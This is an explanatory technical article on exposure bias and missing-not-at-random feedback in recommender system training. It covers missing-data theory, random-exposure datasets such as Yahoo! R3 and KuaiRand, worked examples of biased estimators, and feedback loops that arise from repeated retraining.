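# Exposure bias and missing-not-at-random feedback in recommender system training

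## What an interaction log records and what it leaves out

A recommender system is software that chooses the few films, songs, products or news stories a person sees from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Developers train most such systems on logs of what people clicked, watched, bought or rated. These logs record reactions only to items that people came across, often because an earlier version of the same system showed them, and are blank for everything else. Exposure bias is the error that arises when developers treat items a user never came across as if the user had seen and declined them.

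Nearly all of a typical log is blank. In *From Preference into Decision Making*, Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues used a year of logs from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The logs ran from January 2017 to January 2018 and covered about 22,000 users and 60,000 films. A table with a row for each user and a column for each film would have 1.32 billion cells. Users took 1.16 million positive actions, so fewer than one cell in a thousand would contain anything. The site displayed films 45 million times that year. Even if it never showed the same film to the same person twice, those displays covered at most 3.4% of the cells. For the remaining cells, at least 96.6% of the table, the site never showed the user the film.

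### The recommendation cycle

Services use the log collected under one recommender to train the next. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) describe this process as a three-stage loop in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, a survey of more than 180 papers. Users react to what is on the screen, and the service stores their reactions. Developers then fit a model to the stored reactions. The model selects what users see next, and their reactions become data for the next round. Nothing in this loop assigns items to users at random, so the log is more like hospital records than the results of a clinical trial.

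Users can come across an item through the recommender or by other routes. Chen and colleagues list users' own searches, their friends, the communities and places they belong to, and the item's popularity. A user who never came across an item cannot react to it, so the cell stays empty however much they would have liked it. Developers want to know relevance, meaning whether, or how much, a user would want the item if exposed to it. The log can contain evidence of relevance only where there was exposure, meaning that the user actually came across the item.

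An interaction log can record explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a reaction the user states on a scale, such as one to five stars. Implicit feedback is inferred from behaviour, such as a click, a purchase or the minutes someone spent watching. A one-star rating records a dislike, but behaviour rarely provides comparable evidence. A purchase suggests that the buyer wanted the item, but an ordinary purchase log has no entry for a shopper who looked at it and did not want it. A model trained on purchases alone would have only positive examples, so developers usually take negative examples from the user-item pairs with no recorded interaction. Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues discuss this convention as the "missing as negatives" assumption in *Characterizing Impression-Aware Recommender Systems*.

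Matrix factorization is a standard model for filling in such a table. It learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, then predicts the user's reaction by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If a user has the numbers 2 and 1 and a film has 1.5 and 1, the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The numbers have no preset meaning. Training starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them until the predictions come close to the reactions in the filled cells, and the same lists then give a prediction for every blank cell. Training can skip the blanks when the data are star ratings, but with implicit feedback it usually counts some or all of them as zeros, including those for films the user never came across.

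### What a blank can mean

At least four different histories leave the same empty cell behind:

- The service never showed the item, and the user did not find it another way.
- The item was on the screen, but the user did not notice it.
- The user noticed the item and declined it.
- The user liked the item and the log missed it, for instance because they had watched the film in a cinema.

Only declining is evidence against relevance, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhao, Willemsen and colleagues surveyed users of a live film recommender about films that the site had displayed and they had passed over, and published the results in *Interpreting user inaction in recommender systems* (2018). IntoTheMinds' *Recommendation systems*, a summary of the study, gives the full breakdown of reasons:

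| Reason for taking no action | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the film | 38.6% |
| Not the right moment | 18.2% |
| Had already watched it | 14.6% |
| Other films on offer looked better | 9.5% |
| Wanted to find out more later | 6.9% |
| Would not enjoy it | 5.8% |
| Had already decided to watch it | 5.8% |

As many respondents said they had decided to watch the film as said they expected not to enjoy it. The figures come from volunteers on a single film site, and the largest category relies on people remembering what they noticed. Someone who noticed the film and forgot it would give the same answer as someone who never noticed it. Still, dislike would have to be several times more common than respondents admitted to be the usual reason for passing over a film. One of the researchers concluded in *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) that some of these reasons justify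 dropping the item, while others suggest that the user would benefit from seeing it again.

*Impression-Aware Recommender Systems* (Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 43 papers on recommenders that use records of what was on the screen, and most of those papers count a displayed item without a click as a dislike. The choice of negative examples can greatly affect how well a model ranks items. Zhao and colleagues trained a matrix factorization model on the MovieLens log to separate positive from negative examples, then scored how well it ranked films that users later acted on. The measure was mean average precision over the top eight, where 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.104 with conventionally sampled negatives, but only 0.0006 when the only negatives were films that were displayed but ignored, possibly because it then had no negative examples among films the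 site had not displayed, and so nothing to stop it from ranking them highly. A model that learned only to order pairs of films did about equally well with both kinds of negatives (0.106 and 0.114), so the damage depends on the training method as well as on the data.

Some recommendations logged without a click were never seen by a person. *RARD II* (2018), a dataset of 94 million related-article recommendations, records how many times each recommendation appeared and how many clicks it drew. Its compilers point out that web crawlers also request recommendations without following the links. They put more trust in lists where someone clicked at least one item, since a real reader must have looked at those.

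### Why many datasets have clicks but no impressions

An impression records that a service displayed an item, or a list of items, to a particular user at a particular time. FINN.no, an online marketplace, released thirty days of data that include impressions. Pérez Maurera and colleagues report that the data cover 2.28 million users and 1.31 million items, with 346.66 million user–item pairs in which the item was on the user's screen and 28.28 million pairs with an interaction. Without the impressions, the roughly 318 million pairs in which the item was on screen but the user did not interact with it would be indistinguishable from the nearly three trillion pairs in which the item never appeared.

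Companies often have impression data but do not publish it. According to *ContentWise Impressions* (2020), most industrial datasets with impressions were either released for competitions under terms that forbade redistribution or never released. Privacy and commercial interests limit even what researchers write about the private ones. Outsiders had five public datasets with impressions before 2020, and Pérez Maurera and colleagues have since counted thirteen. Size may be another obstacle, because in most of these datasets the displayed user-item pairs far outnumber the pairs with an interaction, by 143 to 1 in one advertising dataset. There was also little pressure to publish impressions while recommender research focused more on what users did than on what they ignored.

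Only four public impression datasets link each click to the list in which the item appeared. The others record that a user was shown an item and whether they clicked it, but not what else was on the screen or where the item was placed. Impressions also give only an upper bound on exposure, since a user can overlook an item that appears on the page. Many papers nonetheless use the two terms interchangeably.

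### Unused ebooks in university libraries

When a university library doesn't log impressions, its usage data can't show whether readers saw an unused ebook and passed it over or never saw it. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias, 2026) reviews studies of academic ebook collections published since 2018. At Hacettepe University in Turkey, the library opened 35,624 ebooks to its readers before deciding which to buy. Readers used 2,462 of them, and the other 33,162 (93%) had no recorded use. At Stony Brook University in New York, readers used 361 of 3,186 titles over twelve months but downloaded those 361 a total of 6,810 times, so recorded demand was concentrated on a small share of the titles.

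Every title in the Hacettepe pool was available, so lack of access can't explain such zeros, but lack of exposure could. Librarians still have practical reasons to read them as a lack of demand, because a book without recorded use is a candidate for cancellation, exclusion from future purchases and a lower place in search results. COUNTER, the standard for library usage statistics, counts only after a reader has interacted with a title or its description, so it doesn't measure how often a book appeared in a list of results and nobody acted. The library's own pages may also reach few readers. In a 2021 survey of US faculty, 14% said they most often began looking for scholarly material at their library's website or catalogue. The survey asked about scholarly literature in general, so it gives only a rough idea of how many people might come across an ebook there.

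The amount of use recorded depends on the tool used to measure it. For one collection of about 11,000 open-access books and chapters, Google Analytics counted about 3.6 million downloads and COUNTER counted 1.6 million. A COUNTER report can also omit a purchased ebook that nobody opened instead of listing it with zero uses.

Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias break the path to a recorded use into steps, each conditional on the one before. Multiplied together, they give the single usage rate that a library now sees:

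P(displayed) × P(noticed | displayed) × P(selected | noticed) × P(used | selected)

A low rate can come from any of the four factors. Logging impressions would reveal the first, but separating the second from the third would require measuring attention, which libraries do not do and may have good reason not to do. Zero recorded use would indicate that a book has low value only if exposure were independent of both the book's value and the reader's need, and the two authors found no support for that assumption. They also found no study that divides recorded non-use into its causes, though they did not carry out a full systematic review and say that such a study may exist. Many of the 33,162 books may well be of no interest to anyone at Hacettepe, but the usage figures are not enough to identify which ones.

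### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians classify gaps in data by what determines where the gaps fall. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, apply the scheme to recommender data. Let X be the complete table of ratings, including those that nobody has given, and let R be a second table of the same shape with a 1 where the log has the rating and a 0 where it does not. The two tables have a joint probability that splits into two parts:

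P(R, X) = P(R | X) × P(X)

P(X) describes what people think of the items, and P(R | X) describes how some of those opinions reach the log while others do not.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that an entry is missing does not depend on any of the data, or P(R | X) = P(R). A radio service would produce such gaps if it played each listener songs chosen at random and obtained a rating for every song it played.

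Data are missing at random (MAR) when P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs), where X_obs is the set of ratings in the log. The chance that a rating is missing can then depend only on observed ratings. Suppose every user rates the first film of a series, and the service shows the sequel only to users who gave the first film four stars or more. Whether a user's rating of the sequel is missing then depends only on their rating of the first film, which is in the log.

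Data are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance of being missing depends on unobserved data, such as the missing rating itself. Marlin and colleagues, who use the abbreviation NMAR, give the example of a film site whose users mostly watch films they expect to like and rate the films they watch. Low ratings are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Whether ratings are MAR or MNAR determines whether a developer can ignore the missingness when fitting a model. Under MAR, a developer who fits a correct probability model by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable) can ignore it, provided that the models of the ratings and of the missingness share no parameters. The term P(R | X_obs) does not involve the missing ratings, so it factors out and leaves only P(X_obs) to maximize. Under MNAR, that term depends on the missing ratings, and a developer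 who drops it fits the wrong likelihood. A plain average can be biased even under MAR, as with the sequel, whose recorded ratings come only from people who liked the first film. The log alone cannot show whether its gaps are MAR or MNAR, since a direct check would need the missing entries, but ratings collected for randomly chosen items suggest that real feedback is MNAR.

### Related biases and a second meaning

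Chen and colleagues found that researchers in this area use the same term to mean different things. Exposure bias concerns the missing interactions in implicit feedback, and some authors call it "previous model bias" when the earlier recommender causes it. Selection bias arises in explicit feedback because users choose what to rate, so the logged ratings are not a representative sample of all the ratings they would give. Position bias is the tendency of users to interact with items near the top of a list regardless of relevance, partly because they look there first and partly because they trust the ranking. Popularity bias is the tendency of a trained model to recommend popular items even more often than their popularity warrants.

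In research on text generation, "exposure bias" refers instead to a mismatch between how a language model is trained and how it is used. During training, the model predicts each next word from text that people wrote, but in use it continues from its own earlier output.

### A worked case with 1,000 users

In a hypothetical example of the missing-data problem, 500 of 1,000 users would rate an item 5 and the other 500 would rate it 1, so the true mean rating is 3. The system shows the item to 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Everyone who sees the item rates it, so a rating is missing only when the system didn't show the user the item.

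| | Users who would rate it 5 | Users who would rate it 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 500 | 500 |
| Share to whom the system shows the item | 40% | 10% |
| Ratings in the log | 200 | 50 |
| Blanks in the log | 300 | 450 |

The developer has the 250 ratings and the 750 blanks, but the log doesn't record which of the two groups each blank belongs to.

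## Measurements of how observed feedback differs from the full picture

The developer in that example could learn about the 750 blanks by showing the item to a random sample of those users and recording their reactions. Several research teams have done something similar with real users, collecting reactions to randomly chosen items and comparing them with the ordinary log. Researchers call such reactions a random-exposure test set when they use them to score a model.

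### The LaunchCast study

LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, let listeners rate the song that was playing on a five-point scale, and these ratings influenced what their personal station played next. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, Marlin and colleagues recruited US listeners through a link in the player. In total, 35,786 people took part, and the main analysis covers the 5,400 who already had at least ten ratings in the LaunchCast database.

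Participants answered sixteen multiple-choice questions and then rated ten songs, with the option of playing a 30-second clip of each. The researchers drew the ten songs at random from a fixed set of 1,000, so neither the listener nor LaunchCast influenced the selection. They compared these ratings with those the same people had already given to songs from that set in normal use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer in the random sample than in normal use.

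The researchers also compared the two sets of ratings song by song, using a measure called the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ [P_S(v) − P_B(v)] × log₂[P_S(v) / P_B(v)], summed over the rating values v

P_S(v) is the share of a song's random-sample ratings that have the value v, and P_B(v) is the same share in the log. D is zero when the two distributions match. The median D across songs was 0.875 bits. If listeners could only like or dislike a song, and 31% of its random-sample ratings but 69% of its logged ratings were likes, D would be about 0.88 bits. Each song had only about 54 random ratings, so some of the divergence is noise, but probably not most of it.

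People might have rated songs differently because they were in a study. In about 1,700 cases, a participant happened to draw a song they had already rated on LaunchCast, and the two ratings agreed well. But the listeners had chosen to rate all of these songs before, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a short clip of an unfamiliar song gets the same rating as a full play.

Of the listeners who answered the questionnaire, 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. For songs they love, 93.91% said they rate "very often", compared with 36.50% for songs they feel neutral about.

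The participants were volunteers, and the main analysis left out people who rarely rate anything. The 1,000 songs also all had at least 500 ratings already. The study therefore provides little evidence about obscure songs, which listeners are least likely to have come across.

### Do random ratings prove that data are MNAR?

The LaunchCast ratings are clearly not missing completely at random. If they were, the log would be a random sample of everyone's opinions and its ratings would look like those in the survey, which they do not. Missing at random (MAR) is harder to rule out, and Marlin and colleagues note that differing rating distributions are not conclusive evidence against it.

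Logged ratings can be skewed even under MAR, as in the earlier example of the film sequel. LaunchCast's ratings would also be skewed under MAR if it chose songs using only the ratings in its log, played people more of the bands they had rated highly, and got a rating for every song it played. The questionnaire is evidence against this explanation, because listeners said they often don't rate songs they feel neutral about. Marlin and colleagues base their argument against MAR on both the ratings and the questionnaire.

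Popularity is another possible explanation. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* that a log can contain too many high ratings even if the chance of a rating depends only on the item. This happens when popular items are also better liked, and in the LaunchCast data the songs with more ratings do have higher average ratings. But popularity alone can't explain the song-by-song comparison. If the chance of a rating depended only on the song, each song's logged ratings would have roughly the same distribution as its random ones.

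Yahoo! released data from the study as Yahoo! R3, which has become a standard dataset for testing methods that correct for missing feedback. The random part has 54,000 ratings, or 1% of the possible pairs of its 5,400 users and 1,000 songs. That is enough to estimate how common each rating value is overall, but ten ratings per person are too few to show much about any one listener's taste.

### Coat and KuaiRec

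The Coat dataset comes from a simulated online shop with 300 coats. Its creators asked 290 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find the coat they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. The self-selected and random ratings differ here too, but *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) reports a smaller shift than in Yahoo! R3. This is probably partly because Coat's shoppers browsed with filters, while Yahoo! R3's users listened to a station tuned to their taste. Coat's shoppers also had to rate 24 coats whether or not they had strong feelings about them.

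In *KuaiRec* (2022), Gao, Chen and colleagues describe an almost complete table they built from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. They removed advertisements and junk, then selected users and videos so that the users had already watched as many of the videos as possible. For the next 15 days, they changed the app's recommendation rules to show each user the videos they had not yet seen. The finished table covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and is 99.6% full. The remaining cells are blank because some users had blocked certain video makers, which suggests that even these gaps are not random. A larger table, used for training, covers 7,176 users and 10,728 videos, is 16.3% full, and excludes every user-video pair in the smaller one.

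The researchers acknowledge that choosing videos many of the users had already watched favours popular videos. To check whether their selection was representative, they compared six user features and six video features with those of Kuaishou as a whole. None of the twelve differences was significant at the 5% level, though two of the user features came close. The user features include age, location and operating system, so the selected users could match Kuaishou's wider user base on all of them and still have unusual taste.

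Researchers who have a full table can hide part of it to see how the results change, as Gao and colleagues did to test eight conversational recommenders, some of which ask the user questions before suggesting videos. They kept between 10% and 90% of the cells and used the remaining data to simulate users. In the simpler version of the test, each simulated conversation had one correct video. When the researchers kept cells at random, the eight methods ranked in the same order at every sample size. When they favoured widely liked videos, a method that always recommends the most-liked videos did well on small samples and worse as the sample grew. A method that recommends popular videos showed the same pattern when the sample favoured popular videos. A method can therefore score well on a biased log because its recommendations resemble the rule that filled the log.

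In a more realistic version, where a user could have several correct videos, the ranking of the methods changed with sample size even when the observed cells were chosen at random. Random exposure removes the bias in which cells are observed, but a sparse random sample can still give a misleading comparison of methods.

### Random videos in a live feed

In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) collected users' reactions to randomly inserted videos during normal use of the Kuaishou app. They sampled 7,583 videos after filtering out spam and selected more than 200,000 users at random. Each time the recommender produced a list for one of these users, there was a fixed probability that the system would replace one randomly chosen video with a random one from the 7,583. Kuaishou keeps the probability secret, and users did not know about the replacements. The experiment ran from 22 April to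 8 May 2022. After dropping anyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, the researchers had 27,285 users and 1,186,059 random insertions, or about 43 per user.

| Dataset | Ordinary feedback | Random or near-complete feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 | 311,704 song ratings | 54,000 ratings of random songs |
| Coat | 6,960 coat ratings | 4,640 ratings of random coats |
| KuaiRec | 12,530,806 video interactions | 4,676,570 interactions in a table that is 99.6% full |
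| KuaiRand | 322,278,385 video interactions | 1,186,059 random insertions |

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, measured the gap in KuaiRand for 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appear in both the ordinary feed and the random insertions. People watched an average of 33.6% of a video's length in the ordinary feed and 13.3% in the random insertions, with repeat viewing capped at 100%. Across 38 content categories, the share of displays that led to a click differed between the two sources by an average of 29 percentage points, and the share that led to a long view differed by an average of 24.

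Although the users and videos are the same, the ordinary feed shows some videos far more often than others. Zhang and colleagues attribute 27% of the average category gap in watching to this uneven exposure. The other 73% comes from people watching the same video for longer in the ordinary feed. The recommender probably shows a video mainly to people who will like it. But the time of day or the user's mood may also have differed, and KuaiRand doesn't record where a video appeared in the list. The researchers therefore don't claim that the split identifies causes.

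The ordinary log was more reliable about which categories people watch most. Its ranking of categories by watching correlated at 0.78 with the ranking from random insertions, and seven of the top ten categories were the same. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. The gaps were also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between those from the first nine days and those from the last eight. The analysis required each user to have watched videos from at least five categories in the ordinary feed, which excluded about half of users, so these results apply to people with varied viewing.

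Kuaishou now inserts random videos into its recommendations as a permanent practice. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system occasionally adds a video drawn uniformly from the full candidate pool, at a random position in the list, and uses the reactions to train its recommender. Both *ConAlign* and *KuaiRand* call such data "missing at random", but "missing completely at random" (MCAR) is more exact because the selection does not depend on the user or the video.

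Some music datasets also include songs recommended at random. Brost, Mehrotra and Jehan (2019) released 160 million Spotify listening sessions in *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset*, some of which came from uniformly random recommendation. The Piki dataset, described in *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021), has about 500,000 likes and dislikes from 2,723 listeners and labels each song as personalized or random. About a third were random.

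### Users' choices and the system's choices

A rating reaches the LaunchCast log only if the service plays the song and the listener then rates it. The random sample bypasses both steps, so the difference between the sample and the log reflects both effects. These effects can be roughly separated because Marlin and colleagues also estimated the chance that a rating of each value reaches the log. They set aside 400 participants and compared how common each rating value was in those participants' random sample and in their earlier ratings. The table lists these estimates beside the questionnaire answers, assuming that "hate" corresponds to one star and "love" to five.

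| Opinion of the song | Listeners who say they rate such songs "very often" | Estimated chance that the rating is in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 77.56% | 1.4% |
| Don't like | 64.20% | 1.1% |
| Neutral | 36.50% | 2.7% |
| Like | 72.57% | 6.3% |
| Love | 93.91% | 22.5% |

A five-star rating was about sixteen times as likely to be in the log as a one-star rating. Yet listeners said they rate songs they hate almost as readily as songs they love. If that is even roughly true, most of the sixteenfold difference must come from which songs LaunchCast played. Listeners also said they often don't rate songs they feel neutral about. They may misjudge their own habits, and they used ratings to steer their stations, so the songs LaunchCast played partly reflect their earlier ratings.

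In Coat, the gap comes mostly from users' choices, because the workers decided which coats to look at. KuaiRand comes closer to measuring the effect of the system's choices, because the app records watch time without users having to decide to leave a rating, and the random insertion changes only what the system shows.

More recent datasets help researchers study this difference without random exposure. In *Yambda-5B*, Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) published 4.79 billion interactions from a million users of Yandex's music service. Each interaction has a label showing whether it was the user's own action or driven by a recommendation. Researchers can compare the two kinds of interaction, but neither includes reactions to tracks the user never came across. Smucker and Chamani (2025) extended a MovieLens dataset with methods that search-engine researchers use to build test collections,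 so the films people judged were not a random sample.

MovieLens has also asked members how they expect to rate films they haven't seen. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024), in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*, released the answers and warned of selection bias in who responds. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, report that members ignored 98.8% of 3.0 million such prompts. They analyzed 26,020 expectations, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. Those ratings correlated at 0.69 with the members' expectations and at 0.34 with the site's predictions.

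If people can predict their ratings this well, low ratings would go missing, as in the film-site example from Marlin and colleagues, even if the site recommended films at random. But the 551 cases include only films that members rated, so they don't measure how accurately members predict their ratings of films they avoid.

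## What a model learns from an uncorrected log

In the example of 1,000 users, the log contains 200 ratings of 5 and 50 ratings of 1. Their average is (200 × 5 + 50 × 1) / 250 = 4.2, but the mean across all 1,000 users is 3. Statisticians call an average over only the observed data a naive estimator. A model trained without correction inherits this error. Depending on the training method, it can also wrongly treat blanks as dislikes or reproduce the choices of the recommender that produced the log.

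### Averaging over the observed ratings

The size of the error depends on how the chance of being observed varies with the rating:

naive mean − true mean = Cov(p, r) / p̄

Here r is a user's rating, p is the chance that it is logged, and p̄ is the average of p over all users. The covariance, Cov(p, r), is positive when users who give higher ratings are more likely to be in the log. In the example it is 0.30 and p̄ is 0.25, so the log overstates the mean by 1.2. The number of users does not appear in the formula, so with a million users and the same exposure rates, the developer would still get 4.2 and would be more confident in it.

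The same thing happens to a model's prediction errors. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, the developer wants to minimize the average error over all user-item pairs but can compute it only over the observed ones. Developers normally check the result on held-out data, the part of the log set aside before training. A random fifth of the 250 ratings would contain about 40 fives and 10 ones, the same mix as the rest. The table compares two predictions for the item.

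| Predicted rating | Mean squared error on held-out ratings | Mean squared error over all 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 2.56 | 5.44 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Predicting 4.2 scores better on the held-out ratings, although 3 is the better single prediction for the whole population. The test can't reveal the error because the same exposure determined which ratings it contains.

The model can also rank items in the wrong order. Suppose all 1,000 users would rate another item 4. Its logged ratings average 4 no matter who sees it, so the model ranks it below the first item, whose true mean is one point lower. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* that popular items have higher average ratings in four public datasets of books, films, restaurants and local businesses. Some popular items are surely better, but if services also show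 them mainly to people who will like them, a model will overrate them.

A personalized model can avoid part of the error. If users' other ratings reveal which of the two groups they belong to, the model can learn to predict 5 for one group and 1 for the other, and the number of ratings each group supplied matters much less. The remaining error comes from the link between exposure and relevance among users the model can't tell apart, and the strength of that link can't be measured from the log.

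In the KuaiRec tests, a method could score well on a biased log by resembling the rule that generated the log. MovieLens recommends films using collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns across many users' past behaviour. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) therefore expect collaborative filtering to have the same advantage on MovieLens data.

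### Counting blanks as dislikes

Models trained on implicit feedback usually take their negative examples from the blanks. Liang, Charlin and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, describe weighted matrix factorization as the standard factorization model for such data. It gives every clicked pair a target of 1 and every blank a target of 0, but makes errors on blanks count for less. With squared error, it minimizes

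Σ [c × Y × (1 − x)² + (1 − Y) × x²], summed over all user-item pairs

where Y is 1 for a click and 0 for a blank, and x is the model's prediction. The constant c, which is at least 1, sets how much more a click counts than a blank.

Liang and colleagues give the example of a listener who loves bands like Radiohead but has not played some Radiohead tracks, perhaps because they never came across them. Suppose the model has learned the numbers 1 and 0.5 for the listener and 0.6 and 0.4 for one of these tracks, so its prediction, the dot product, is 0.8. The log records no play, so the training target is 0. One step of gradient descent on the track's numbers, with a step size of 0.1, changes them to 0.44 and 0.32, and the prediction falls to 0.6. The size of the change is proportional to the prediction, so for a given listener, training most strongly lowers the scores of the unplayed tracks that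 the model would otherwise recommend first. The model uses the same track numbers for every listener, so this step also lowers the track's score for other people with similar tastes.

Clicks from those other people push the track back up. Its final score therefore depends on how often similar users click it, and that rate mixes relevance with exposure. Suppose the model can't tell 1,000 users apart, and the service shows two items without regard to who wants them:

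| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who want it | 500 | 200 |
| Share of users who see it | 10% | 80% |
| Clicks | 50 | 160 |
| Score with c = 1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Score with c = 10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

More than twice as many people want item A as item B, but item B gets the higher score because a larger share of users click it. If q is the share of users who click an item and c is the weight given to clicks, the score that minimizes the loss is cq / (cq + 1 − q). This score rises with q for any positive c, so increasing c raises both scores but never puts item A first.

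Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, prove a general version of this result, assuming that a user clicks an item exactly when they are exposed to it and it is relevant to them. The loss is unbiased for every pair only if the probability of exposure equals both 1/c and 1, which requires c to be 1 and every user to see every item. However, a good ranking doesn't require an unbiased loss. If all items had the same exposure, their order by clicks would match their order by relevance, so the damage to the ranking comes from uneven exposure.

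In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) object to the zero targets for a different reason. Training labels as 0 the same items that the model will later have to rank, so a model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would predict 0 for all of them and couldn't rank them. Models trained this way can rank those items only because developers limit how closely they fit the data.

Their alternative, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), trains on pairs of items. For each user it takes an item i that the user clicked and an item j that the user didn't click, and adjusts the model to increase

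ln σ(x_i − x_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the user prefers i to j. BPR never compares two unclicked items for the same user, so it doesn't push all unclicked items towards the same score. But an item that the user would want and never saw can appear in that user's pairs only as j, the item the model is trained to score lower.

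BPR also ranks item B first in the example. If clicks on the two items are independent, 42 users clicked only A and 152 clicked only B, so most of the comparisons favor B. But if wanting one item is also independent of wanting the other, 400 users want only A and 100 want only B.

### Learning from an earlier policy's choices

A recommender can also directly learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing which items to show. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of each logged item in proportion to the reward it earned, such as a click or minutes of watching. This works if the policy that produced the log, called the logging policy, is the one being trained, but logs usually come from older policies.

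Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, built a recommender of this type for YouTube and demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten items. Item i always earns a reward of i, so the best policy always shows item 10. The logging policy favours the low-reward items, showing item i with probability (11 − i)/55, which is 18.2% for item 1 and 1.8% for item 10.

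If β_i is the logging policy's probability of showing item i, r_i is the reward and π_i is the new policy's probability, uncorrected training on this log maximizes the sum of β_i × r_i × ln π_i. The probabilities must add up to 1, which puts the maximum at

π_i = β_i r_i / Σ_j β_j r_j

In the simulation, this makes each item's share i(11 − i)/220. The best and worst items each get 10/220, or 4.5%. Items 5 and 6 get the most, 13.6% each, because they combine middling rewards with middling exposure. The expected reward rises from 4 under the logging policy to 5.5, but the maximum is 10. A developer who compared the two policies would see an improvement of more than a third and might be satisfied with it.

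Multiplying each reward by the ratio of the new policy's probability of showing the item to the logging policy's probability removes the error, and training then converges on item 10. When Chen and colleagues added this correction to the live YouTube system, the share of its recommendations from outside the most frequently recommended videos nearly tripled. This suggests that the uncorrected model had been recommending some videos largely because earlier models had done so.

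### Retraining on the new policy's log

Now suppose the service draws items at random according to the new policy's probabilities, logs the results, and trains again on that log alone. Each round multiplies an item's share by its reward and rescales the shares to add up to 1. After n rounds, the shares are proportional to iⁿ(11 − i).

| Rounds of training | Share of item 10 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
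| 0 (logging policy) | 1.8% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 22.2% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 46.1% | 9.2 |
| 20 | 78.1% | 9.7 |

Item 10 becomes the most frequently shown item after round 7 and accounts for more than half of all displays after round 11. For any other item i, the ratio of its share to item 10's after n rounds is (11 − i) × (i/10)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. With unlimited data, the best item's share of displays therefore approaches 100%, even though no round corrects for exposure. Repetition slowly undoes the original bias in this example, whereas *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes biases as accumulating from one iteration to the next.

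This recovery requires every item to keep some chance of being shown. An item whose share starts at zero stays at zero, because zero times any reward is zero. Many services also show only the K items with the highest scores instead of sampling from the model's probabilities. If the service in the example showed the top four after the first round, it would show items 4, 5, 6 and 7. The next log would contain only those four, so the service would show them again. Their average reward would stay at 5.5, while the four best items average 8.5.

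Finite data can eliminate items even when the service samples. If the first log contains only 100 displays, item 10 has a 16% chance, (54/55)¹⁰⁰, of not appearing in it. A model that sets each item's share from that log alone would then give item 10 a share of zero. If rewards are clicks, an item can also drop out because the few people who saw it happened not to click. The risk is greatest for items that earlier policies rarely showed, including good ones.

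Unlike the recommender in this example, real recommenders share information between similar items, so an item missing from the log can still get a score. Developers also often train on older logs as well as the latest one, which can keep a rarely shown item in the data for longer but also slows the move away from the original policy's choices.

### Simulated and live studies of repeated retraining

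Most studies of repeated retraining are simulations, which let researchers compare a recommender that keeps retraining with an identical one that trains once. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, using a recommender that either trained once or retrained at every time step on all the data so far. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped, relative to the overlap under a recommender that knew everyone's tastes, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

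When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above this ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it kept rising above the ideal for every recommender except one that chose at random, with no matching gain in how much users valued the items. Users' tastes never changed in the simulation, so the extra overlap came from what the recommenders showed them.

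Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, ran the same kind of comparison in a simulation based on GPS records from Boston, Chicago, Detroit and San Francisco. In each area, 4,000 to 8,000 simulated residents kept their recorded daily schedules, while a recommender suggested places to eat. The recommender retrained every week for about three years, each time on the previous four months of visits.

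In the last six months, 21–71% of food venues got no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the area and the algorithm. When the algorithms trained only once, the range was 5–30%. Retraining accounted for 55–75% of the unvisited venues. A venue with no visits in the four-month window dropped out of the recommendations, as an item does in the ten-item example once its share reaches zero.

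These figures probably overstate what would happen in a real city. In the main version of the simulation, residents followed the recommendations on every food trip and picked among 20 suggested venues according to the recommender's scores, so their visits gave the recommender no new evidence about what people liked. In the ten-item example, by contrast, the rewards steer later rounds towards better items.

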